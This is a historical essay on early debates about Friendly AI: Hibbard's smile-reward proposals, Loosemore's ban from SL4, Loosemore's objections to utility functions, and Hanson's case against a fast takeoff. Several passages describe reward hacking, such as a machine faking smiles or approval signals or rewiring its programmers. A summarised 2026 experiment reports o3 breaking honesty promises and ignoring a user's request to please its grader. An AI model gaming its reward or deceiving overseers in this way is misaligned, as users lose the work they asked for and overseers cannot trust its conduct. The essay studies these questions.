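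The criticism is strong against this draft, since a law that names one goal makes any error in that goal compulsory. But a legislature can require inspections and licences without choosing a goal. Yudkowsky's distrust of Congress also left open a problem that Hibbard raised in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce its design. In 2003 Yudkowsky saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on someone who opposed it, which seems to leave building AI first as the main safeguard. Hibbard came to see contempt for the general public in the Institute's attitude, which reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

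### Smiling faces

The mannequin example reappeared in 2006, with smiley faces in place of mannequins. Yudkowsky had circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. One of them quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard proposed that engineers first build relatively simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

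Suppose the trainers show a system three photographs of smiles, labelled as positive, and some photographs of frowns, cats and boats, labelled as negative. The labels fit a rule that is roughly "a person who is smiling", but they also fit "anything with this arrangement of curves", so the photographs don't determine which rule the system has learned. The two rules give different answers for a microscopic model of a smile, which no trainer thought to include.

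Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. In the story, a neural network seemed to learn to pick out camouflaged tanks in photographs but then failed the Pentagon's own tests, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to detect cloudy weather. He later admitted that he had never found an original source for the story.

Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a face.

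Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell them apart, since any program can check that two images differ. But he argued that greater intelligence would not guarantee that the machine classified them differently when assigning rewards. A few days earlier, he had written that programmers do not give an AI its code to check for mistakes, because the AI "*is* the code". He repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Magical Categories* (2008), a post on Overcoming Bias.

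### What a machine knows and what it pursues

Hibbard's charge of contradiction conflates two parts of his own design, one that understands the world and makes plans and another that scores the results. In the 2001 version, the builders take the scoring part from a simpler, earlier machine and then freeze it. The planner may become clever enough to know exactly what people mean by a smile, but it has no reason to rewrite its score to match. Similarly, a child paid by the page to read can know that the parents want understanding and still skim.

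Accuracy also helps less than Hibbard supposed. A recogniser that misjudged one image in a million would be excellent at sorting photographs, but a powerful machine searching for the easiest way to get a top score will seek out that image. Even perfect recognition of smiles would not be enough, because a smile is only evidence of happiness. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that wired a person's face into a permanent smile and then made copies.

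Hibbard had already published a better answer than hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the recogniser should keep learning, with agreement from people as its reward. He argued in June 2006 that a sufficiently intelligent mind with this reward would learn to classify things as people do, and people agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

This revision removes the frozen recogniser. Yudkowsky thought it only moved the problem, since the machine could now manufacture signs of agreement, such as tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He was right that a strong machine may find it easier to produce a signal than what the signal stands for. But people could keep correcting the revised machine as long as they controlled the signal, so it would be much safer in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

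Hibbard had some reason to feel badly treated. The book's editors wanted Yudkowsky to name the people he was arguing against, so he searched Hibbard's journal articles for a suitable quotation. Hibbard asked him to use the 2004 paper, or at least to test a stronger design, such as one that counted the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people gained nothing, and averaged people's happiness, so that creating more people gained nothing. Yudkowsky dismissed these refinements as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He kept the old quotation because he found nothing in the later papers as clear to outsiders. He offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal, and the published chapter includes one.

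*Magical Categories* was ruder. In it, Yudkowsky used Hibbard to illustrate that nobody has to pass a test before talking about AI morality. This was harsh public criticism of Hibbard's competence, but he could still post to SL4 and the AGI list. The closest sign of exclusion in the correspondence is in a postscript from June 2006, where Hibbard mentioned that his recent messages to extropy-chat had all bounced. He did not know why, and asked somebody to forward the message he was writing.

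### The dialogue of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, by 2012 the executive director of the Singularity Institute, invited Hibbard to a written debate. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) contains the messages they exchanged from April to July. They agreed at the start that AGI was likely this century and that it posed existential and other serious risks. Hibbard still thought the political problems were harder than the technical ones. He was less afraid of a machine that failed to learn human values than of one that learned its wealthy owners' values and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

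Muehlhauser was more receptive than Yudkowsky had been. He called the political problem very hard too, and was not sure which was harder. He raised the idea of treating superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he warned that this might start an arms race. But he doubted that the public, once educated about AI, would make wise decisions.

Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser largely agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a utility function built from people's preferences would avoid it. Muehlhauser answered that most people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would welcome a painless extinction, and that nobody has defined "human" precisely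 enough for a machine.

Hibbard softened "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" but kept his conclusion. He admitted that he had no proof and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. He also accepted that recent papers had shown problems with agents whose goal is a reward sent from outside. This was a considerable concession, because he had earlier told Yudkowsky that prohibiting reinforcement learning would eliminate intelligence.

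### The prize paper

In December 2012 Hibbard presented a new design at AGI-12, a research conference in Oxford. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* starts from the problem that a machine needs powerful learning to find out what people value, but a powerful machine is unsafe until it has learned those values. Hibbard divided the work between two agents.

1. **The first agent learns and does not act.** Separate, human-level programs talk to people on its behalf, and it observes the results. From this history, h, it reports the program q that makes P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|) as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that q would produce the observations. The second favours short programs, because each extra bit of length |q| divides the score by four. The agent makes no predictions about what its report will cause, so it has no reason to slant it.
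2. **The second agent acts.** It uses the learned model to ask simulated versions of living people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and chooses actions that lead to high ratings. A curved function gives more weight to people with low ratings. If the curve were a square root, for example, raising one person from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 0.13 to the total before averaging, and raising another from 0.8 to 0.9 would add about 0.05.

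The simulated people judge the future by their present values, so the agent gains nothing by making real people easier to please. The agent also averages only over people who already exist, so it has no incentive to create contented new ones.

This design differs greatly from rewarding a machine for smiles. The agent now derives its goal from its best model of what people want, so its goal depends on what it knows. But if the simulated people misjudge some very strange future, the agent would still pursue something that real people don't want. It would also need far more computation than is practical, as Hibbard later acknowledged.

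In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute announced that it had awarded Hibbard the $1,000 Turing Prize for the paper and named him as a new research associate. Hobson (2012) reported the award for the University of Wisconsin in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*. According to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013), Hibbard wrote the paper before he became an associate, and his two papers at the conference were partly inspired by the dialogue with Muehlhauser and built on an Institute paper.

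That is good evidence that the Institute influenced Hibbard. He also had some influence on the Institute. Its *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites him and another researcher for the idea of a utility function that values states of the world instead of reward. This counts as absorbing a critic's idea and crediting him, but Hibbard had not proposed the idea in 2003, and it was his remedy for a weakness in reward-based agents.

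The Institute's position on politics changed less. The newsletter mentioned political action as one way to reduce the risk from AI, but the Institute planned to spend a much larger share of its own money on research. It had just held a week-long workshop on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

Seven years later Hibbard thought the paper had been largely forgotten. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) he called his agreement with Stuart Russell's new book, *Human Compatible*, "a form of vindication". Russell wanted machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Both men suggested modelling each person separately and showing people possible futures to judge. Their proposals are less alike on uncertainty, because Hibbard's agent settles on the single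 most probable program, although it can keep relearning it.

Hibbard claimed that he and Russell agreed, but did not suggest that Russell had borrowed anything. He also conceded that his paper should have mentioned inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Russell had co-written an early paper on that method in 2000, so he could have reached the idea independently. The book supports Hibbard's 2012 design, which he developed after abandoning much of the design that Yudkowsky attacked.

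### Regulation after the mailing lists

Hibbard ended his 2019 article by calling for mandatory standards, as he had in 2003. He had been right that wealthy organisations with enormous computers would build the most powerful AIs. Governments also moved in his direction. The Institute for Law & AI describes the European Union's AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework specifically for AI. In California, S.B. 1047 would have required risk assessments for highly advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026).

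Yudkowsky said in 2003 that he had never heard anyone call for a specific regulation. In April 2024 an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, published an entire model bill, which Zvi Mowshowitz examined in *RTFB* (2024). By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind about government action. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for a ceiling on the computing power used to train AI and for the tracking of chips. He wanted governments to stop the most powerful training runs, whereas Hibbard had thought a ban impossible.

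None of this shows that lawmakers, or Yudkowsky, got the idea from Hibbard. Hibbard modeled his proposed inspectors and treaties on nuclear regulation, and compared AI rules with those for cars and household chemicals. Later drafters could draw on the same precedents and on much older ones, such as the rules adopted after boiler explosions in the nineteenth century.

### Rewards and graders in 2026

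Reinforcement learning had a similar revival. AI companies now commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, engineers train a second model to predict those judgments, and the second model's scores become the first model's reward. Hibbard's 2001 plan also used a learned recogniser to supply the reward for a more capable machine. But the newer method rewards answers that people approve of, which is not the same as making them happy, and the similarity is not evidence that its developers had read him.

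The method's success is evidence against Yudkowsky's 2006 view that reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence, though language models also learn a great deal from predicting text. The method has also made the dispute over smiling faces partly testable, since researchers can now study whether a trained model does what people want or what it predicts will score well.

These two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where they conflict. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewarded completed tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred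 honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
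| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader rewarded even ones. The model understood the user's request but set it aside to satisfy the grader.

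These results favour Yudkowsky on the narrower question. Hibbard expected a more intelligent machine to develop its simple rewards into a fuller concern for people, but further training in this run made the model more responsive to its grader instead. This was not a direct test of his proposal, because the grader did not measure human happiness and the people training the model could have added safety training. The results also do not show that reinforcement learning is "invariably fatal", since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

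A model may behave well only while it believes a grader is watching. Højmark and colleagues point out that, under supervision, a model that seeks approval for its own sake looks the same as one that seeks it to protect some other goal. A commenter on *Magical Categories* suggested the second possibility in 2008, saying that a weak machine would behave well mainly to trick its programmers.

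## Richard Loosemore's ban from SL4

In late August 2006, about two months after his dispute with Hibbard over smiling faces, Yudkowsky banned Richard Loosemore from SL4. Loosemore was a cognitive scientist who also worked on AI, and for at least a year he had been telling the list's members that they misunderstood how an intelligent machine would be motivated. The quarrel just before the ban was about a psychology experiment involving a bank teller named Linda, though in 2012 Loosemore said he was banned for raising his objection about machine motivation.

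### The objection to utility functions

Loosemore put his objection most plainly in a 2012 LessWrong comment. He wrote that the Singularity Institute assumed future AIs would run on a utility function, a mechanism that so far existed only in theory. He thought a mind built that way would quite likely be too unstable to reach human-level intelligence, let alone become a threat. A different kind of motivation system, he wrote, "might" (his emphasis) be extremely stable, which he took to mean friendly and safe.

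If Loosemore was right, the dangerous machine in the dominant framing would never work, and machines that did work would not pose that danger. One reader objected to the last step, because a machine must be stable to be safe but can also be stable and consistently bad.

Loosemore had posted an earlier and bolder version to SL4, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), in the same month as Geddes's parting message. He assumed that an AI would have an intellect and, underneath it, a set of motivation modules that determine what it finds pleasant. He then imagined a machine whose designers had given it only curiosity.

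1. The machine reads about motivation and inspects its own blueprint. It learns that its pleasure in discovery comes from a module that somebody installed.
2. It realises that it could install other modules, and so could come to enjoy anything at all, even making paperclips.
3. It considers which pleasures to adopt. Some choices could run out of control and wipe out all sentient beings. Loosemore called these "divergent", and he counted having no morals among them. Adopting compassion would limit all its later choices, so he called that "convergent".
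4. It has no criterion for choosing, but it knows that sentient beings produced it, so it leans slightly towards compassion.

He expected the first machine to choose to shut down its rivals until it could redesign their motivations too, though he did not claim that this outcome was a law of nature.

Another subscriber, Brian Atkins, had already objected that understanding a goal does not create a wish to change it. He argued that nothing in the software of a machine whose only goal is paperclips will lead it to override that goal. Loosemore replied that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son, regretted it afterwards, and would have switched off his anger for good if he could. He said this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" and not from any further module.

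The example works against him, because he regretted shouting out of care for his son. A father who didn't care could understand his own temper just as well and not try to change it. Step 4 has the same gap, since a machine that leans towards the beings that produced it already values something. Atkins was more convincing in this exchange, but some of Loosemore's later versions of the objection don't depend on this argument.

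### The Linda problem

On 3 May 2006 a subscriber asked Yudkowsky what he thought of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* made many detailed predictions. Yudkowsky replied with part of a chapter he had written on cognitive biases for Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The excerpt described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to their subjects as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable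 than the first, or in symbols, p(A & B) ≤ p(A). Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Yudkowsky argued that adding details to a forecast makes it less probable. For example, somebody is more likely to create AI by any method than by reverse-engineering the human brain. He thought Kurzweil's book contained "far, far too many details to be true", but acknowledged that one could say the same of a physics textbook, and that he ought to pick one of the details and show that it was wrong.

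Loosemore answered about two hours later in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006). He argued that people are good at working out what an incomplete question means, and that in ordinary conversation the second option would suggest that Linda is a bank teller and *not* active in the feminist movement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 4% chance that she is both a bank teller and a feminist. The chance that she is a bank teller but not a feminist is then 1%. Someone who reads the question as Loosemore did compares 4% with 1% and correctly picks the feminist bank teller, without breaking any rule of probability.

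Yudkowsky's message also included passages he had cut from an earlier draft of the chapter. Loosemore's reading of the Linda question cannot explain one of the experiments in those passages, because no subject saw both options. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. A separate group estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood, and gave significantly higher figures. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes and was estimating the chance of a flood from other causes, though he said this was a possible explanation that somebody would have to test. That may well be what happened, but the group was asked about all floods, so leaving some out is how it made the error.

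An experiment with dice, which his May message did not discuss, is harder for him to explain. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up somewhere in 20 rolls. The first sequence was RGRRR. The second, GRGRRR, was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so nobody could roll it without also rolling the first. Starting from any given roll, the first has a chance of about 0.8% and the second about 0.5%, but 65% of the students bet on the second, which has a larger share of greens. When the experimenters explained why the first was more likely, 76% of subjects agreed and switched. It is hard to see what unstated meaning the students could have read into a bet on dice, and the switching suggests that most of them recognised a mistake.

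The experiments mattered to Loosemore because of what they implied about AI. He thought people are bad at strict probability because they normally use mechanisms that are much more useful. A researcher who sees human thinking as a bad design that correct calculation should replace might never notice evidence that those mechanisms are powerful. The quarrel about Linda and his objection to utility functions both came from his belief that the human mind was the best available guide to building an artificial one.

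### The quarrel in August

The argument had resumed by August. Yudkowsky had dismissed the alternative reading of the Linda question as old and "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday", and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore protested that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. He said he accepted that people get these questions wrong, but he disputed the explanation. The mechanisms that interfere with logic might simply be faulty, he said, or they might be parts of a powerful system that could not function without them.

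Loosemore had also tried the dice question. He chose the second sequence because he was hurrying and didn't notice that the first was shorter. He wrote sarcastically that he must be "stupid and irrational". On 25 August Yudkowsky replied that Loosemore had just reproduced the standard result along with its standard explanation. Yudkowsky said Loosemore had judged the sequences by how well they resembled the die instead of by how probable they were, and that any book on the subject covers this "representativeness heuristic" in its first chapters.

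Yudkowsky was right about that, and the mistake was embarrassing for someone who claimed to know the field. But the two were closer on the larger question than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky agreed that such heuristics often give useful results, and pointed out that researchers who call them "fast and frugal" emphasise their evolutionary advantages. Loosemore's second possibility resembles the position of these researchers. The best known of them, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, is a prominent critic of Kahneman.

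Loosemore had defended his expertise by naming researchers. He had discussed these issues extensively with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, whom he knew from the universities of Bangor and Warwick, and less extensively with Nick Chater. In 1987 he had studied Phil Johnson-Laird's work at length. He also named several others who he thought would take his side. Yudkowsky looked up Oaksford and Johnson-Laird, found no papers by either on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know which field was under discussion.

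The search was a poor check. Johnson-Laird was on the list as someone whose work Loosemore had criticised, so only one of the two names was a supposed ally. Yudkowsky did not look up Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who are well known for their research on human judgment. He was entitled to doubt Loosemore's grasp of the literature, but the dice answer was much better evidence than the search.

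His stated complaint on 25 August was Loosemore's ignorance. He wrote that he would not call Loosemore's claims "bluffing", because someone who did not know a field existed could not know he was ignorant of it. He advised Loosemore to read the book *Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

The next evening Loosemore sent the list part 9 of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). It repeated his message of 3 May under a new title, "What Happens When Humans are Not Perfectly Rational?", without changing the argument or answering anything Yudkowsky had written since. SL4's rules discouraged going over old ground, and reposting old messages in at least nine parts was a clear breach. The reposting may also have been a farewell, if he already expected to be removed. He could still post on the evening of 26 August, so the ban cannot have taken effect before then.

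### Accounts of the ban

Most of the testimony comes from a 2012 argument on LessWrong, after Loosemore had brought up the ban again. The participants were either recalling events from six years earlier or had just read the old thread.

| Speaker | Account |
|---|---|
| Loosemore | He offered to accept the verdict of any outside expert, and Yudkowsky banned him to prevent that |
| Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute | The messages that led to the ban were dishonest |
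| Phil Goetz, who saw many of the emails | Loosemore was undiplomatic but obviously not a troll, and Yudkowsky dismissed him as a stupid one instead of answering him |
| Another former subscriber | Yudkowsky was basically correct, but the ban was "more than a little bit disproportionate" |
| A reader who went through the thread | Loosemore mostly knew the subject, but seemed "somewhat dishonest" or at least extremely imprecise |
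| A second reader | Both men behaved badly, and neither man's faults justified a ban |

Loosemore's order of events has some support from one of his critics. The second reader in the table thought it obnoxious of him to ask for an adjudicator while losing an argument, but also placed the request before the ban. That order doesn't establish Yudkowsky's motive. Yudkowsky might have wanted to avoid an expert's verdict, as Loosemore believes, or he might have taken the request as another sign that the argument would never end.

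The request was more sensible than its critics allowed, because an expert could have said within a day whether experiments had ruled out Loosemore's reading of the Linda question, and whether Chater or Tetlock worked in a relevant field. Yudkowsky owned the list and was a party to the dispute. The Extropians' 1998 rules let a person facing removal appeal to a panel of members who held no office, but SL4's posting rules had no similar provision.

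By the time of the ban, the complaint against Loosemore had changed from ignorance to dishonesty. According to a reader who sympathised with him, Yudkowsky inferred that Loosemore was lying about being a cognitive scientist because he did not recognise a variant of a standard reasoning experiment. The reader added that people forget obvious things in heated online arguments, and that some cognitive scientists are not very good. Loosemore said that Yudkowsky had taken his words out of context to make him appear to say things he had not. A former subscriber who had followed the quarrel at sixteen thought it very unlikely that Yudkowsky would lie like that, but admitted not having understood all the technical details.

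The accusation of lying seems weak. Loosemore had named the people he had studied and argued with, and a subscriber could have checked this. By 2012 he was teaching cognitive neuroscience, among other subjects, at Wells College in New York State. This doesn't prove that he knew the literature on biases in 2006, but a cognitive scientist can know little about one part of the subject.

Loosemore's own account is not quite consistent either. In one comment he wrote that Yudkowsky had forbidden the other subscribers to discuss Loosemore, and in another that Yudkowsky had told them to stop discussing the topic. Closing a thread was a normal power of SL4's moderators, but forbidding people to mention a banned member would have been much harsher.

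Yudkowsky therefore gave Loosemore's competence, and then his conduct, as the reasons for the ban. The content of Loosemore's views is an unlikely reason, because Yudkowsky tolerated other critics. Hibbard had attacked the Institute's whole approach on the same list for three years, and Yudkowsky was rude to him but did not ban him. Loosemore had presented his own theory of motivation a year before the ban. One of the former subscribers also mentioned John Clark, who had not been banned despite spending many years misunderstanding arguments based on Gödel's theorem, wilfully in that subscriber's opinion.

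The comparison with Clark also counts against Yudkowsky, because it suggests that SL4 had no consistent standard for what counted as wasting people's time. Loosemore may have been banned because he argued directly with the owner and would not stop. One commenter in 2012 thought Yudkowsky had been unusually hostile to Loosemore compared with other critics. Loosemore agreed about the hostility, but said that derogatory remarks had gone on for a long time before the ban and that members of the Institute had kept attacking him for six years after it.

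### Whether subscribers left

Goetz also recalled that traffic on SL4 fell for months after the ban, "probably because most participants felt disgusted", and that Goertzel made a new list that many people moved to. Another commenter called this fairly strong evidence that Loosemore had a legitimate complaint.

Goetz gave no figures, and lower traffic that autumn would not by itself show that people left in disgust. As a commenter replied, people sometimes withdraw from a forum because they dislike quarrels of any kind. SL4 had also been losing regulars to its chat room for years, and in November 2006, less than three months after the ban, Overcoming Bias opened with Yudkowsky as a leading contributor. A decline that began in September would fit Goetz's explanation better than one that began in November, but a decline that lasted through the winter would fit either disgust or a move to Overcoming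 Bias.

The new list that Goetz remembered cannot be Goertzel's AGI list, which was already running in 2003, three years before the ban. Ed Heflin replied on it to a message dated 9 January 2003, and Yudkowsky sent his first answer to Hibbard to its address that May. Goetz may have meant Goertzel's Singularity list. Goertzel has written that he started both lists in 2004, but he misdated the AGI list by more than a year, so his date for the Singularity list is weak evidence. Goetz may also have remembered people moving to a list that already existed.

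Loosemore also wrote about motivation on the AGI list and on extropy-chat, where he was still posting in February 2011. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), he described himself to another subscriber as "one of only a handful of people on this planet" able to build a strong AI. Claims like that probably did not help persuade people to consider his arguments.

Loosemore also wrote a chapter with Goertzel for *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection published in 2012, six years after the ban. The same book included *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser, then head of the Institute, and Louie Helm.

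### The genie and the nanny

In a 2012 article, Loosemore attacked a popular example in which someone tells an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine that misunderstood the instruction so badly would misunderstand much else, including which end of a weapon to point at its enemies, and so would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer, answered in 2013 with the example of a genie that knows what its master means but doesn't care. A superintelligence, he argued, would understand the instruction, perhaps better than the person who gave it, but would act on whatever goal its programmers had put into it. They could try to write "do what we mean" into the machine at the start, but it would not yet understand the phrase, so they would have to spell it out in code and might get it wrong. By the time the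 machine was clever enough to see their mistake, it would have no reason to correct it. Muehlhauser had made the same distinction between capability and motivation to Hibbard the year before.

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had wrongly attributed to him the argument that a machine too stupid to be friendly would be too stupid to be dangerous. His point was that the machine's supposed behaviour was incoherent, because it was brilliant at outwitting people who tried to switch it off but could not see that making people happy involves giving them some say in it. He thought anyone who believed in such a machine had to show that it was possible.

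He developed this in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He argued that an AI that reasons about the real world must know its reasoning can go wrong, because its probabilities contain errors and it often has to cut a search short. In his scenario, the programmers tell the AI that the dopamine plan came from such an error, and the disaster happens only if it replies "I don't care". Loosemore called this refusal to reconsider the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that it contradicts what the machine knows about itself, and that even the worst-designed machine of this type would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

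A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identified the main weakness. The machine can be humble about its beliefs, but its goal is not a belief. If its goal is to bring people's brain chemistry close to a recorded sample, it learns from the programmers' protest that they wanted something else. It can agree with them completely and carry on without contradicting itself.

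The paper is stronger on a smaller point. Yudkowsky had considered giving an AI extra code to check its plans with its programmers, and warned that the AI might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine required to check *before* acting would rewire anyone first. Yudkowsky's argument works if the machine's goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, because rewiring them would make them very satisfied. It applies less easily to a rule that the machine must check before it acts. A designer might still write that rule badly, but the rewiring would no longer follow directly from the goal.

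### Swarms of weak constraints

As an alternative, the paper proposed "swarm relaxation", which Loosemore based on neural-network research from the 1980s. The system has a great many small elements, which need not represent anything recognisable. Weak constraints connect them, and the system can break any constraint at a penalty. The elements keep adjusting to one another until the system settles into a state that violates the constraints as little as possible. The system's motivations work the same way as its thinking, so no single written goal controls it.

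Suppose a hospital machine must choose between treating patients' pain and sedating everybody. One constraint, with a weight of 10, is that charts should record no pain. A machine with only this constraint would sedate everyone. But this machine has another 60 constraints, each with a weight of 1, that count against mass sedation for reasons such as patients objecting and families wanting to talk to them. Sedation breaks all 60, for a total penalty of 60. Treatment leaves a little pain on some charts, for a penalty of at most 10, so the machine chooses treatment. It would do the same even if the designers had forgotten 20 of the small constraints.

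The example shows why Loosemore expected such systems to tolerate mistakes, but the safety comes largely from the number of considerations, not from the swarm. A utility function that included all 61 considerations at the same weights would also choose treatment. The safety also depends on the mistakes being more or less independent, because if the machine learned all 60 small constraints from the same misleading examples, they could all be wrong together.

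Loosemore cited human beings as evidence that swarm systems work, since about seven billion of them existed, whereas nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind. That is a reasonable argument about what is likely to work, but human beings are poor evidence that such a mind is safe, since people with great power have often done terrible things with it.

A correspondent on the AGI list had raised another problem with Loosemore's design. It was safer because it had no mechanism for improving the efficiency of the whole system, but evolution would favour adding one, and so would people who wanted the system to improve itself. Competition could then gradually turn a stable machine into something more like the one Loosemore thought impossible.

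Loosemore later posted the essay on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Readers could now examine his objection at length on a site run by the people it criticised. In the comments, he admitted that the paper did not describe swarm relaxation in enough detail to settle how such a system would correct itself. He called most of the comments constructive, though his karma had fallen by 13 points in a couple of days.

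### How far trained models fit the dispute

Today's language models resemble the systems Loosemore described more than the logical machines he criticized. Their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually, and nobody writes a utility function into them as a list of goals. A typical model computes each word in a fixed series of steps instead of letting its parts settle, so it is not a swarm relaxation system in his exact sense. The resemblance is not evidence that anyone adopted his ideas, because his ideas and today's models both grew out of the same neural-network research.

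Language models also weaken one of Bensinger's premises. He assumed that programmers would have to set the machine's goal before it could understand ordinary language. With language models, the order is usually reversed. A model first learns to predict text, and in doing so learns a great deal about what people mean. Engineers then train it to behave in a certain way. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to principles written in plain English, and engineers train it on the results. This is close to using the machine's own understanding to shape its motives, which Loosemore's critics had considered much more difficult than he did.

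But understanding what people want has not guaranteed that a model acts on it. The reinforcement-learning experiments on OpenAI's o3 are a partial test, because engineers used a numerical reward, though only as a training signal and not as a goal written into the model. The model set aside a user's request to satisfy its grader, as Bensinger described. This also counts against Loosemore's 2014 prediction, since the model could distinguish the request from the reward and did not correct itself.

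## Overcoming Bias: a co-author who disagreed and a commenter who was moderated

Yudkowsky owned SL4, but he shared Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, who ran it. Yudkowsky wrote for the blog almost daily, and Hanson and a commenter called Caledonian regularly told him he was wrong. Hanson argued against a fast takeoff in a series of posts in November and December 2008. Caledonian attacked one post after another, and Yudkowsky removed some of his comments.

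### The case for a fast takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would change the world enormously and was worth thinking about in advance. They also had an unusual reason to keep arguing. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's conclusion and knows that the other knows theirs. Hanson had written about this theorem, and both men took it to mean that somebody was making a mistake if a disagreement lasted.

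Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to rewrite its own code could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements, which neither evolution nor people had been able to do. Natural selection produced human brains, but those brains did not make natural selection any faster. People then invented writing and science, which helped them invent more, but their brains stayed much the same.

A simple formula, which is cruder than anything Yudkowsky relied on, shows why he thought this mattered. Let I be the machine's ability. If outside engineers improve it at a constant rate, I grows in a straight line. If the machine does the work itself, the rate depends on how able it already is:

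dI/dt = a × I^p

The exponent p measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose ability, I, starts at 1 and a is 1 per year. With p = 0.5, ability reaches about 12 after five years. With p = 1, it reaches about 148. With p = 2, the formula gives infinite ability after one year, which in a real machine would mean growth until it hit some physical limit. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving machine would probably either stall or improve very rapidly, because progress at a comfortable speed for people required a very particular rate of diminishing returns.

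As evidence, he pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do vastly more, and natural selection doesn't seem to have needed ever greater effort to get there. His other example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction died away as long as each neutron led on average to fewer than one more, but it doubled every couple of minutes when that average reached 1.0006. A project that crossed a similar threshold a few weeks before its rivals might be far ahead by the time they crossed it.

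Yudkowsky also discussed a case that seemed to count against his theory. Around 1980 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for making changes. It had some striking successes and then ran out of useful improvements. Yudkowsky concluded that Eurisko had been below the threshold. He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory hard to test, because it could be given for any self-improving program that stalls.

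### Hanson's objection

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims to have tools that improve one another. It says that if investors fund it and let it keep the tools secret, it will soon outcompete the rest of the world. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical. Toolmakers have always used their tools to make better ones, but each gain is usually small and other firms soon copy it. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had a plan much like UberTool's in the 1960s. His group produced the mouse and a good deal of modern computing, but other people made most of the money.

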